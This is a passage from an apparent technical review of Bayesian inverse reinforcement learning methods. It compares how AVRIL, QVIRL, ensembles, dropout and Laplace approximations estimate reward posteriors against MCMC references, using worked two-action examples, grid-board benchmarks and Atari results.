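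At $\lambda=1$, AVRIL's distribution collapses onto the single most probable reward function under the exact posterior, where the two rewards differ by 1.13. That peak is a reasonable summary of the posterior in this case, but it is a worse one when the prior is wide. If the prior standard deviation is 10, the exact posterior of the difference peaks near 3 but has a mean near 12, because almost any large positive difference explains the expert's choices equally well.

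More data don't help much. Suppose the expert makes the choice a million times and picks action 1 in 88% of cases, which shows that the difference is almost exactly 1. The exact posterior then gives almost no chance that action 2 is better. AVRIL with $\lambda=0.5$ still puts that chance at 33%, even though its Q-network estimates the difference correctly. Its reward distribution is therefore far too wide in the one direction that the demonstrations determine.

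### Tests against MCMC samples

Bajgar and colleagues first compared AVRIL with MCMC samples in the ValueWalk paper, on the nine-square board where they had already checked ValueWalk against PolicyWalk. AVRIL converged in 43 seconds. Some of its reward distributions were so narrow that the paper plots them on a reward axis about a quarter as wide as the one for the MCMC samples. The true rewards of the exit (10) and the obstacle (−30) were both extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior.

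The single Q-function is one cause of the failure at the obstacle. The other is that the expert never steps on that square, so the offline version never updates the reward there, and the obstacle looks no worse than most other squares. Bajgar and colleagues report that the dynamics-aware version corrects this. They don't give the value of $\lambda$ for this board, so we can't compare the widths with the formula.

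The 2026 test is more informative because it uses three values of $\lambda$. Bajgar and colleagues ran the dynamics-aware version of AVRIL with five expert trajectories on the nine-square board described earlier, where the exit is worth 100 and the prior standard deviation is 66. With $\lambda=0.2$, AVRIL's posterior standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where the MCMC samples gave values between 40 and 64. AVRIL's posterior was therefore at least 200 times too narrow in those states.

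A change in either direction gave a completely different posterior. At $\lambda=0.5$ the variance collapsed to near zero everywhere, with a standard deviation below 0.001 in eight states. At $\lambda=0.1$ the posterior essentially went back to the prior. The formula predicts the following standard deviations if the two networks agree:

| $\lambda$ | One consistency term per KL term | Five consistency terms per KL term | Observed |
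|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | 47 | Close to the prior (66) |
| 0.2 | 59 | 0 | Below 0.2 in five of nine states |
| 0.5 | 47 | 0 | Below 0.001 in eight of nine states |

The observed collapse fits five consistency terms for each KL term, and the board has five actions. The ValueWalk paper also describes a dynamics-aware version with one KL term per state and one consistency term per state and action, which would give the same ratio. The match isn't conclusive, because the QVIRL paper describes both terms as running over all states and actions. The formula printed in the QVIRL paper also sums densities instead of log densities. If the code did the same, a collapsed posterior would be optimal for every positive $\lambda$, and whether training reached it would depend on the starting point.

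With five terms, $\lambda=0.2$ is exactly at the threshold, where the formula reduces to $\sigma^2=\sigma_0 e$. A typical disagreement of 1 between the networks then gives a standard deviation of about 8, while a disagreement of 0.0006 gives 0.2. Small differences in how well the networks fit each state could explain why some states collapsed at this setting and others didn't.

AVRIL's reward distributions and state-value estimates were also centred near zero in almost all states, but its predictions of the expert's actions agreed with the data. Both findings would make sense if AVRIL settles near the most probable reward function. With $\beta=2$ and two actions, a gap of 2 between the Q-values gives the better action a probability of 98%, so small rewards explain the demonstrations well. The prior has a higher density at small rewards than at large ones, but it is so wide that most of the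 exact posterior's probability lies much further from zero.

Mandyam and colleagues, a separate group, found the opposite error. On their 2×2 grid, AVRIL's distribution for one square was mostly flat, while the original Bayesian sampler gave samples close to the true reward. A more informative prior didn't fix this. The formula allows both kinds of error, because a small $\lambda$ leaves the posterior close to the prior and a state without demonstrations may keep its initial width.

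### Can tuning fix it?

Chan and van der Schaar describe $\lambda$ as the strength of the constraint but, as Bajgar and colleagues note, give no guidance on choosing it. For their main comparison, Bajgar and colleagues used ten held-out boards to pick the value that brought AVRIL closest to a set of MCMC samples. AVRIL's 90% intervals still contained the true reward only 52% of the time on the 100 test boards.

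A single $\lambda$ can't reproduce how the exact posterior's width varies from state to state, because the formula makes every state's posterior variance the same fraction of its prior variance, apart from the effect of disagreement. Tuning $\lambda$ also requires MCMC samples from similar problems, and these usually take too much computation to produce in the large problems for which Chan and van der Schaar developed AVRIL.

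Choosing $\lambda$ by how well the Q-network predicts held-out actions would take less compute, but it wouldn't test whether the reward distribution's variance is right, because those predictions don't use the variance.

### AVRIL's own evidence

In 2021, Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL's reward posterior on a 10×10 board with a reward of 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else. They plotted heat maps of the posterior mean and standard deviation next to a map of how often the expert visited each square. The standard deviation was high where the expert rarely went and low along its usual routes. They interpret this pattern as uncertainty about unexplored parts of the board.

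Chan and van der Schaar didn't compare the maps with MCMC samples, although PolicyWalk could probably have produced enough samples for a board this size within a few days. They also rescaled the maps, which therefore show which squares are more uncertain than others but not whether any of the standard deviations are right.

Even the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the offline version never updates squares that the expert didn't visit and updates rarely visited squares less often. Unfinished training could therefore produce much the same map. The corner with the reward is the most visited square, yet its standard deviation is about halfway up the scale. Uncertainty in the exact posterior needn't decrease with visits either. On the nine-square board in the ValueWalk paper, the exit's reward remains uncertain even though the expert heads for it.

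The evidence for AVRIL as an imitation method is much better. Chan and van der Schaar tested it on records of intensive-care patients, where it predicted whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator with 89.1% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for the best competing method. When it also had to predict antibiotic treatment, the figures were 75.4% and 71.6%. On three simulated control tasks, it matched the demonstrator's performance with at most 15 trajectories, though some specialised imitation methods needed fewer.

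They also trained a new policy using only the reward AVRIL learned from the patient records. Its accuracy was 87.5% on the ventilator task and 71.8% on the combined one, so the learned reward contains useful information about the doctors' decisions. But these results measure the Q-network's performance and how useful the learned reward is for training. A method could do equally well on them even if its posterior variance were badly wrong.

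The single Q-function can hurt predictions when demonstrations are scarce. In the ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues measured the probability AVRIL gave to the expert's actions in held-out trajectories of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task with four possible actions. With the fewest demonstrations, the average log probability was about −10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.005%. A distribution over Q-values would have made such extreme predictions less likely, because averaging over plausible Q-functions spreads the probability across more actions.

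Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that AVRIL is an approximation and call for more exact methods or guarantees on how far it can diverge from the exact posterior. The variance formula suggests that no useful guarantee can cover the original objective at every setting. When $\lambda$ is large enough for the variance to collapse, the reverse KL to the exact posterior grows without limit. With a smaller $\lambda$, it can still do so as demonstrations accumulate, because the exact posterior keeps narrowing in some directions and AVRIL's does not.

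## Does modelling uncertainty over Q-values close the gap?

QVIRL (Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning; Bajgar et al., August 2026) replaces AVRIL's single estimate of the Q-values with a probability distribution over them. On 100 random boards, its reward posterior was much closer to the MCMC reference than AVRIL's was, and it wasn't overconfident. However, a method that ignored the demonstrations would get nearly the same score as QVIRL on two of the measures where QVIRL does best. QVIRL's objective also doesn't generally lead to the exact posterior, even with unlimited data.

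### How QVIRL works

QVIRL repeats these steps until the loss stops falling:

1. Describe the Q-values by a joint Gaussian. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs the mean and standard deviation of their Q-value, plus an embedding, which is a short list of numbers. The closer two embeddings are, the more strongly the two Q-values are correlated.
2. Convert the Q-values to rewards with the Bellman equation, as ValueWalk does. The equation contains the highest Q-value in the next state. The maximum of several Gaussians isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian that has roughly the same mean and variance.
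3. For each demonstrated step, compute the probability that a Boltzmann-rational expert takes the observed action, averaged over the distribution of Q-values. This average has no closed form, so QVIRL uses an approximate formula.
4. Compute the KL divergence from the reward distribution to the prior. Both are now Gaussian, so there is an exact formula.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the loss

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_R\Vert p\big),$$

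where $q$ is the distribution over Q-values and $q_R$ is the resulting distribution over rewards.

None of these steps requires planning. Unlike in AVRIL, the width of the distribution affects the likelihood, so the demonstrations can narrow the posterior directly. On a board, the loss includes the distance from the prior only once and has no constant like AVRIL's $\lambda$ to tune.

The joint Gaussian also keeps the correlations between Q-values, which a mean-field approximation would lose.

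Bajgar and colleagues describe a variant for rewards that depend only on the square. Like ValueWalk, it uses one value $V^*(s)$ per square, and it computes the reward as $R(s)=V^*(s)-\gamma\max_a\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*(s')]$.

### Error from the maximum

The method for step 2 goes back to Charles Clark, who in 1961 derived the exact mean and variance of the maximum of two correlated Gaussians $A$ and $B$. If $\omega$ is the standard deviation of $A-B$ and $\alpha=(\mu_A-\mu_B)/\omega$, the mean is

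$$\mathbb{E}[\max(A,B)]=\mu_A\Phi(\alpha)+\mu_B\Phi(-\alpha)+\omega\,\varphi(\alpha),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For more than two actions, one takes the maximum of the first two, treats it as Gaussian, compares it with the third, and so on. Hennig (2009), in *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, calls a similar extension to more variables heuristic, because the intermediate maxima aren't really Gaussian.

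The error in Clark's method is usually small. For example, if five independent Q-values each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their maximum has mean 1.16 and standard deviation 0.67, and Clark's method gives 1.16 and 0.65.

A simpler alternative, which Bajgar and colleagues call max-mean, uses only the distribution of the action with the highest mean. In the same example, it gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It underestimates the value of the next state, so it overestimates the reward for going there. Bajgar and colleagues tested max-mean on a nine-square board using MCMC samples. It made no difference in most squares, because one action in the next square was clearly best. It visibly overstated the reward in two squares where the best next action was uncertain. They recommend max-mean as a starting point for new implementations but use Clark's method for their main results.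 They don't show the same test for Clark's method.

*Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (Kučera and Zimmermann, 2026) gives a better idea of how accurate Clark's method is. It concerns a rover whose wheel rests on the highest point beneath it, so the wheel's height is a maximum over uncertain terrain heights. The paper compared Clark's method with 20,000 random draws per path segment. For individual maxima, the method's standard deviations were typically within 1.4% of the correct value. For the cost of a whole path, which combines many maxima, the standard deviation was 3.5% or 6.1% too small, depending on the terrain map, mostly because of errors in the covariances between maxima. QVIRL uses the same rule for these covariances, so its reward posteriors may also be a few percent too narrow for this reason, which is negligible next to AVRIL's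 errors.

Treating the rewards as Gaussian also makes the KL term slightly too small. Of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the lowest KL divergence to a Gaussian prior. If the true distribution of the rewards is skewed, its KL divergence to the prior is higher than QVIRL's formula gives.

### Error from the averaged softmax

The formula in step 3 comes from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*:

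$$p(a|s)\approx\left(\sum_{a'}\exp\left(-\frac{\beta(\mu_a-\mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1+3\beta^2v_{aa'}/\pi^2}}\right)\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the mean Q-value of action $a$, and $v_{aa'}$ is the variance of the difference between the Q-values of $a$ and $a'$. Uncertainty shrinks the gap between two actions, which moves their predicted probabilities closer together.

Lu and colleagues rewrite the softmax as a combination of comparisons between pairs of actions. They average each comparison separately, which they call the mean-field step, and approximate each average by a sigmoid with a shrunken gap. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) derives a simpler version of the formula that also ignores uncertainty about the other actions. QVIRL's version keeps that uncertainty, including the covariances.

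Bajgar and colleagues compared the formula with averages over 10,000 random draws and found it reasonably accurate, though less so when the Q-values were less correlated. However, they tested it with only two actions. With only one pair to compare, the mean-field step causes no error. The remaining error comes from the sigmoid and grows to at most about 2.3 percentage points when the Q-values are very uncertain.

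The error can be much larger with five actions, the number on the benchmark boards. Let $\beta=2$, and suppose four actions have a known Q-value of 0 while the fifth has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The fifth action is better than the rest about half the time, usually by so much that the expert nearly always takes it. On average, the expert takes it 41% of the time. The formula gives 20%, because it ignores the variances when the means are equal. This is an extreme case, since neighbouring squares usually share some of their uncertainty, but the two-action test couldn't have revealed the problem.

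The approximate probabilities also need not add up to 1. Lu and colleagues rescale them so that they do, but the formula in the QVIRL paper doesn't include this step. Lu and colleagues leave a precise analysis of the error to future work. Sampling Q-values would avoid the formula, but Bajgar and colleagues report that this was slow, made training unstable and gave worse policies, although they didn't tune it much.

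### Why the objective doesn't target the exact posterior

QVIRL's loss contains the log of an average likelihood, while the ELBO contains the average of the log likelihood. *Direct loss minimization algorithms for sparse Gaussian processes* (2020) identifies this as the main difference between the ELBO and an objective that trains a model directly for prediction. The ELBO heavily penalizes a distribution for including even a few rewards that make the demonstrations very unlikely. Under QVIRL's loss, those rewards matter only to the extent that they lower the average likelihood, so the data narrow the distribution less.

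Lai, Linero and Yao (2024), in *Predictive variational inference*, study a family of objectives that includes this one. They point out that these objectives generally don't lead to the Bayesian posterior, even in the limit of infinite data. They see this as an advantage when the model is wrong, because the method can then predict better than exact Bayesian inference. But here the goal is to approximate the exact posterior, so the mismatch is a source of error.

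In the earlier two-action example, we can calculate the size of the error. The table shows the difference $d$ between the two rewards.

| Choices observed | Exact mean and variance of $d$ | QVIRL's mean and variance of $d$ | Chance that action 2 is better: exact, QVIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 50%, 50% |
| One, for action 1 | 0.96, 1.08 | 0.71, 1.67 | 17%, 29% |
| Three, all for action 1 | 1.43, 0.78 | 1.26, 1.09 | 3%, 11% |
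| A million, 88% for action 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.45, 0.90 | 0%, 6% |

QVIRL learns too little from each choice here, almost entirely because it takes the log of the average likelihood, whereas a true ELBO averages the log-likelihood. With a true ELBO, the best Gaussian after three choices has a mean of 1.42 and a variance of 0.69, which is close to the exact posterior but slightly too narrow.

In the last row, the exact posterior has concentrated at a difference of 1, but QVIRL's has not. Many distributions over $d$ predict that the expert picks action 1 in 88% of cases, and the likelihood term in QVIRL's loss has the same value for all of them. The KL term then selects the one closest to the prior. Lai and colleagues prove that their method converges to the truth when the model is correct, but their proof requires that only one distribution gives the best predictions, and here many do.

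The error depends on the prior and on how often the expert repeats a choice. If the prior is very wide compared with $1/\beta$, the exact variance of $d$ after any small number of identical choices is about 36% of the prior variance. QVIRL's variance is 72% of the prior variance after one choice and 38% after three. On the benchmark boards, the expert makes at most 25 choices across 64 squares and probably repeats few of them, so QVIRL's posterior is likely to stay closer to the prior than the exact posterior does, unless QVIRL's other errors cancel this one.

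### Skewed rewards and separate peaks

A Gaussian can't exactly fit a skewed posterior, even with a perfect objective. On the nine-square board with an exit worth 100, Bajgar and colleagues found that QVIRL matched the MCMC samples well for the values of the squares. It matched them less well for the more skewed rewards, but still roughly reproduced their means and variances.

The Bellman equation probably explains part of the skew. The maximum of several similar Gaussians has a longer positive tail, and the reward formula subtracts this maximum, which lengthens the reward's negative tail. Drawing Q-values from QVIRL's Gaussian and converting each draw to rewards exactly would therefore recover some of the skew. Bajgar and colleagues say such sampling is feasible after training, and they also suggest transforming the Gaussian to allow for skewed Q-values.

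A Gaussian also can't represent separate peaks, such as those in the earlier example of an expert walking towards a fork. Hennig gives an example with the same structure, in which evidence about the maximum of two quantities produces a distribution with two peaks.

### The test on 100 boards

The main comparison uses 100 random 8×8 boards. Bajgar and colleagues generated each one as follows:

1. Draw a reward for each of the 64 squares from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3.
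2. Make each square terminal with probability 10%, and then make the 10% of squares with the highest rewards terminal too.
3. Let the agent stay or move in four directions, with a 10% chance that a random action replaces the chosen one. The discount rate is 0.9.
4. Start an expert with $\beta=2$ from random squares and record five demonstrations of at most five steps.

ValueWalk then drew 5,000 samples from the reward posterior to serve as the reference. QVIRL and AVRIL received the same demonstrations, the correct $\beta$ and the transition probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues used the dynamics-aware version of AVRIL with the tuned $\lambda$.

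The table shows their averages, together with a baseline they didn't include, the prior alone.

| | Wasserstein-1 distance to ValueWalk | Log density of the true reward | True rewards inside 90% intervals | Expert's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | Total variation from ValueWalk's predicted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | −2.432 | 88.8% | 91.0% | 0 |
| QVIRL | 0.486 | −2.437 | 90.1% | 91.3% | 0.207 |
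| AVRIL | 1.704 | −7.568 | 52.1% | 72.7% | 0.250 |
| Prior only | Not reported | −2.52 | 90% | About 90% | Not reported |

The baseline depends on reading the 3 in the prior, $\mathcal{N}(-1,3)$, as a standard deviation. If it were a variance, the prior would have a log density of −1.97 and would beat ValueWalk. The paper uses the same notation for the nine-square board's prior, $\mathcal{N}(0,66)$, and the posterior widths reported for that board make sense only if 66 is a standard deviation.

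### AVRIL's errors are more than a matter of width

If AVRIL's posteriors were unbiased Gaussians and all too narrow by the same factor, coverage of 52% would imply standard deviations about 43% of the correct ones and a log density of about −3.8. The actual log density is −7.6, so the posteriors must also be badly off-centre in some squares, or far narrower in some than in others. Both are plausible, since Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's means were biased towards the prior, and on the nine-square board its variance collapsed in some squares but not in others.

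AVRIL has no distribution over Q-values, so it can't directly give intervals for the expert's action probabilities. On the boards, Bajgar and colleagues instead sampled rewards from AVRIL's posterior and solved the planning problem for each sample. The 72.7% therefore measures AVRIL's reward distribution, not its Q-network. This workaround requires the repeated planning that AVRIL was designed to avoid.

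### How much did QVIRL learn?

QVIRL clearly isn't overconfident on average. It is harder to tell whether it learned as much from the demonstrations as it should have, because the prior alone would match its coverage and have a log density only 0.08 lower. If QVIRL stays too close to the prior, as the two-action example suggests it might, these columns would barely show it.

QVIRL's coverage is closer to 90% than ValueWalk's, but QVIRL may still be the worse approximation to the exact posterior. If ValueWalk's samples represent the exact posterior, then the exact posterior's coverage on these boards is only 88.8%, a shortfall that the mismatched prior could explain. QVIRL's higher coverage would then mean that its intervals are slightly too wide, by about 4% if it has no bias.

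The Wasserstein distance is more informative because it compares QVIRL directly with the reference. The distance is 0.486, about 18% of a typical posterior standard deviation. Sampling noise would account for only about 0.07 of this if the draws were independent. A uniform error in interval width can't explain the distance either, because intervals 22% too narrow would cover about 80% of the true rewards, and intervals 22% too wide would cover about 95%. Most of the distance probably comes from means that are somewhat off, from skew, or from posteriors that are too wide in some squares and too narrow in others.

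The natural comparison for QVIRL's distance of 0.486 from ValueWalk is the prior's distance, which can be roughly estimated. ValueWalk's log density is only 0.09 above the prior's, so the demonstrations reduced the typical standard deviation from 3 to about 2.75. The prior would be about 1.0 from ValueWalk if the demonstrations narrowed every square's reward equally, and about 0.4 if all the information concerned a fifth of the squares. QVIRL may therefore have closed half of the distance between the prior and the exact posterior, or almost none of it.

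On either assumption, the prior's distance would be lower than AVRIL's 1.704. This is odd, because AVRIL reverts to the prior when $\lambda$ is small, and Bajgar and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to minimise this distance on the held-out boards. They don't list the values they tried, and may not have tried low enough ones. AVRIL's score may partly reflect a poor choice of $\lambda$, although a lower value would only have moved AVRIL closer to the prior, which ignores the demonstrations.

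QVIRL's advantage over AVRIL is smallest for predicted actions. Its Wasserstein distance is 71% lower, but its total variation is only 17% lower. QVIRL's total variation of 0.207 means that, in a typical square, it and ValueWalk place about a fifth of the probability on different actions. The approximate softmax may be part of the reason. Bajgar and colleagues used it to score QVIRL's predictions on Atari games, but they don't say whether they also used it on the boards.

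Other evidence suggests that QVIRL learns from the demonstrations. Its policies earn almost as much reward as ValueWalk's on the same boards, and it is nearly as good at choosing where to collect the next demonstration.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement over AVRIL comes from modelling uncertainty over Q-values, because QVIRL also keeps correlations between rewards and weights the prior correctly without a tuning constant. Running QVIRL with independent Q-values would show how much the correlations matter, but Bajgar and colleagues don't report this test.

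### Who has checked these results?

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Bajgar and colleagues presented QVIRL only in August, at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal, and they promise code in the paper but don't link to a finished release. Four of QVIRL's five authors also developed ValueWalk, so the same group built the method, the reference and the test, and adapted the competing method.

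This wouldn't necessarily favour QVIRL. ValueWalk doesn't assume a Gaussian posterior or use either of QVIRL's approximate formulas, so QVIRL's main errors should show up as distance from the reference. The group also adapted AVRIL to make the comparison fairer. For QVIRL, they tuned only the learning rate and the weight decay (which keeps the network's weights small), with at most five tries for each.

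The evidence against AVRIL is a little broader than the evidence for QVIRL's accuracy, which comes only from the paper that introduced QVIRL. Bajgar and colleagues, largely the same group as QVIRL's, had already reported in 2025 that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were unreliable for choosing new demonstrations. Mandyam and colleagues, who are independent of that group, also found that AVRIL's posterior fitted poorly on their 2×2 grid, though there it was too flat rather than too narrow.

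## Do ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations cover the exact posterior?

Ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations do not reliably cover the exact posterior. All three start from one or more best fits to the data and then derive a spread, but that spread often has little to do with how uncertain the reward remains given the data. An ensemble can have no spread at all, dropout's spread depends on a setting the user picks, and a Laplace approximation misses any skew in the posterior.

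No published study appears to have tested these methods against MCMC samples of a reward posterior on small boards, where the samples would be an accurate reference. The evidence against the methods therefore comes from calculations in small examples and from experiments that compare them with each other on neural reward models.

### What a plain ensemble samples

If the fit includes a prior, each member of a plain ensemble ends up at a peak of the posterior. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) reports Choi and Kim's suggestion that several standard methods, including maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, can be understood in this Bayesian way.

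When the posterior has only one peak, every ensemble member arrives at the same reward function, so the ensemble has zero spread however wide the posterior is. In the two-action example, where the expert picked action 1 three times, every member gives $r_1=0.57$ and $r_2=-0.57$, and adding more members does not increase the spread.

The same thing happens with some neural reward models. *RewardUQ* describes how some researchers save computation by keeping a pretrained network fixed and training only several separate linear output layers on top of it. With the usual penalty on large weights, each layer has the same single optimum, so layers trained to convergence on the same data would agree exactly.

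Leaving out the prior restores some spread across ensemble members, but this spread does not measure posterior uncertainty. In the two-action example, training never changes the sum of the two rewards, so the variance of the sum across members is the variance it had at random initialization. The difference between the rewards keeps growing until training stops, because a larger difference always fits the three identical choices slightly better.

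*RewardUQ* addresses a version of this problem in ensembles trained on preferences. Adding a constant to all rewards leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the members' rewards can differ by arbitrary constants, producing a large standard deviation that doesn't reflect real uncertainty. A penalty that keeps the rewards centred near zero prevents this.

Plain ensembles do better when the posterior has several peaks. In the earlier example, an expert walks towards a fork three times instead of taking a known reward of 3. The posterior peaks at $(r_A,r_B)=(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, and random starting points lead to each peak about half the time. A large ensemble therefore gives each reward a variance of 2.25, compared with 2.90 under the exact posterior, whereas a single Gaussian fitted by variational inference may cover only one peak. But with five members, an ensemble has a 6% chance of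 landing entirely on one peak. In less symmetric problems, the share of members at a peak depends on how many starting points lead there, which needn't match the peak's probability.

When all layers of a neural network are trained, the loss has many optima, so ensemble members rarely agree completely. They tend to differ most on inputs unlike the training data, as they should. But the size of the differences comes from the architecture, the random initial weights and the length of training, which together act as an implicit prior.

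### Perturbing the data and the prior

There is a way to make an ensemble sample the posterior, at least in one special case. Suppose the data are noisy linear measurements of the rewards, $y=Xr+\varepsilon$, where the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_0$. Each member then does the following:

1. Add fresh random noise $\tilde\varepsilon$ to the data, with the same variance $\sigma^2$.
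2. Draw a reward function $\tilde r$ from the prior.
3. Find the $r$ that minimises

$$\frac{\lVert y+\tilde\varepsilon-Xr\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}+(r-\tilde r)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(r-\tilde r).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r=\Lambda^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top(y+\tilde\varepsilon)}{\sigma^2}+\Sigma_0^{-1}\tilde r\right),\qquad \Lambda=\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\Sigma_0^{-1}.$$

The mean of $r$ is the exact posterior mean, and its covariance is $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda\Lambda^{-1}=\Lambda^{-1}$, the exact posterior covariance. Since $r$ is also Gaussian, each member is an independent, exact draw from the posterior.

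Matching the exact posterior variance requires perturbing both the data and the prior. With one unknown reward, one measurement, and a variance of 1 for both the prior and the noise, the posterior variance is 0.5. Perturbing only the data or only the prior gives a variance of 0.25, and perturbing neither gives zero.

The method is only approximate for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning because an expert's choices aren't Gaussian measurements. One can't add Gaussian noise to a choice, and resampling the demonstrations has no effect when all three are identical. One can instead multiply each demonstration's log likelihood by a random weight drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1.

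In the two-action example, the prior draws alone give the sum of the rewards the correct variance of 2, because the data don't affect the sum. They give the difference between the rewards a variance of 0.35, and adding the random weights raises this to 0.44, still well below the exact 0.78. So perturbed fitting corrects the variance in directions that the data don't inform, but the ensemble remains too narrow in the direction that they do.

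A wide prior produces a different error. If the prior standard deviation is 10, action 2 is better in about half of the prior draws. Fitting moves each of these draws only as far as the three choices require, so about half of the ensemble members cluster at differences just below 3. The exact posterior spreads nearly all its probability over a range that includes much larger differences.

*RewardUQ* includes roughly half of this method. It adds a penalty that keeps each ensemble member's weights near their random starting values, to preserve diversity. This would be the same as drawing from the prior if the penalty's strength matched the variance of the starting values, but in practice the strength is a tuning constant.

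### Dropout's spread depends on the dropout rate

Suppose the last layer of a network computes the reward as a sum of contributions $c_i$, one from each unit. Dropout switches off each unit with probability $p$ and scales up the others by $1/(1-p)$, so that the average stays the same. For given network weights, the variance of the reward is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2.$$

Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the standard deviation. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect the standard deviation only through the fitted contributions. A large reward made up of a few large contributions gets a wide distribution even if the data determine it precisely.

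Suppose we represent each action in the two-action example with one unit and apply dropout to the most probable rewards. The variance of the reward difference is 0.07 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 0.64 at a rate of 0.5. With a million choices, as in the earlier case, the exact variance is nearly zero, but dropout at a rate of 0.5 still gives a variance of 0.5. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work on the same defect, which is that dropout's distribution doesn't concentrate as the data grow.

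Tuning the rate against a reference posterior would have the same drawback as tuning AVRIL's $\lambda$, because a single number can't make the width vary from state to state as it should.

### Laplace uses the curvature at one point

Unlike a plain ensemble, a Laplace approximation keeps the prior's full width in directions that the data don't inform, because its covariance is the inverse of the curvature at the posterior's peak. In the two-action example, it gives the sum its correct variance of 2.

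The Laplace approximation approximates the difference less well. It is centred on the peak of the skewed posterior (1.13) instead of its mean (1.43), has a variance of 0.66, and puts too much probability on low values. It gives action 2 an 8% chance of being better, compared with 3% under the exact posterior and 4% under the best Gaussian found by variational inference.

This error gets much worse with a prior standard deviation of 10, where the posterior density of the difference peaks near 3 but has a mean near 12. The density drops sharply to the left of the peak and slowly to the right. The Laplace approximation uses the curvature at the peak, which averages these two slopes, to fit a symmetric Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5.4 instead of the exact 8.4. After three choices of action 1, it still gives action 2 a 29% chance of being better, while the exact probability is 0.2%.

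Bajgar and colleagues used similarly wide priors on their nine-square boards, so a Laplace approximation would probably fit the skewed rewards there badly.

Implementations can add errors of their own. For a linear output layer trained on preferences, the curvature is

$$H=\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top+\lambda I,$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior, and $w_i=p_i(1-p_i)$ for a predicted preference probability $p_i$. To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and omits the weights $w_i$, which is the same as setting them to 1. But $w_i$ is never above 0.25, and it is about 0.05 when the model is 95% sure. The shortcut therefore counts each comparison as at least four times as informative as it is, and clear ones as twenty times. In the two-action example, it would reduce the variance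 of the difference from 0.66 to 0.08. Multiplying all the standard deviations by a constant afterwards can't undo this, because the directions that the data don't inform were correct to begin with.

| Two-action example | Difference: mean, variance | Variance of the sum | Chance that action 2 is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.43, 0.78 | 2 | 3% |
| Plain ensemble | 1.13, 0 | 0 | 0% |
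| Ensemble with prior draws | 1.26, 0.35 | 2 | 0% |
| Ensemble with prior draws and random weights | 1.20, 0.44 | 2 | 2% |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 1.13, 0.07 | 0.07 | 0% |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 1.13, 0.64 | 0.64 | 0% |
| Laplace | 1.13, 0.66 | 2 | 8% |
| Laplace without the weights | 1.13, 0.08 | 2 | 0% |

### Five samples are too few

Even if every ensemble member were a perfect draw from the exact posterior, a small ensemble would often miss the true reward. Suppose the true reward also follows the exact posterior, as it does when the prior and the model of the expert are right. Then the $N$ members and the true reward are $N+1$ independent draws from one distribution, and each is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. The true reward falls outside the range of the members only if it is one of these two extremes, which has a probability of $2/(N+1)$. The chance that the range contains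 it is therefore

$$1-\frac{2}{N+1}=\frac{N-1}{N+1}.$$

| Members | Chance that their range contains the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 19 | 90% |
| 50 | 96% |

This holds for any continuous posterior. Real ensemble members are usually closer together than posterior samples would be, so their range will usually cover less of the posterior.

Using the mean and standard deviation of the members instead of their range helps a little if the posterior is Gaussian. With five members that are exact draws from the posterior, the usual 90% interval, 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, contains the true reward 79% of the time. It would need to extend 2.34 standard deviations to reach 90%. The width also varies a lot by chance. One time in ten, the standard deviation of five exact draws is either below 42% or above 154% of the correct value.

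Ensembles of five networks are nonetheless common. Brown and colleagues trained five in 2020, as did Zhou and Biyik (2026) in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Dropout and Laplace approximations aren't limited to so few samples, since drawing a hundred from them takes little computation.

### The nearest test: Atari games

The closest published comparison is in the appendix to Brown and colleagues' paper on learning from ranked demonstrations. Their method, Bayesian REX, trains a network to summarise each moment of an Atari game in 64 features, freezes the network, and runs MCMC on the 64 weights that turn the features into a reward. Each game has 12 demonstrations and 66 pairwise preferences between them. The appendix compares Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five networks and with a single network using 50 random dropout masks at a dropout rate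 of 0.5.

They first trained a game-playing policy on each learned reward and recorded its average true score:

| Game | MCMC, mean reward | MCMC, most probable reward | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,505 | 5,870 | 5,925 | 7,243 |
| Breakout | 391 | 393 | 254 | 53 |
| Enduro | 488 | 135 | 282 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 735 | 606 | 0 | 0 |
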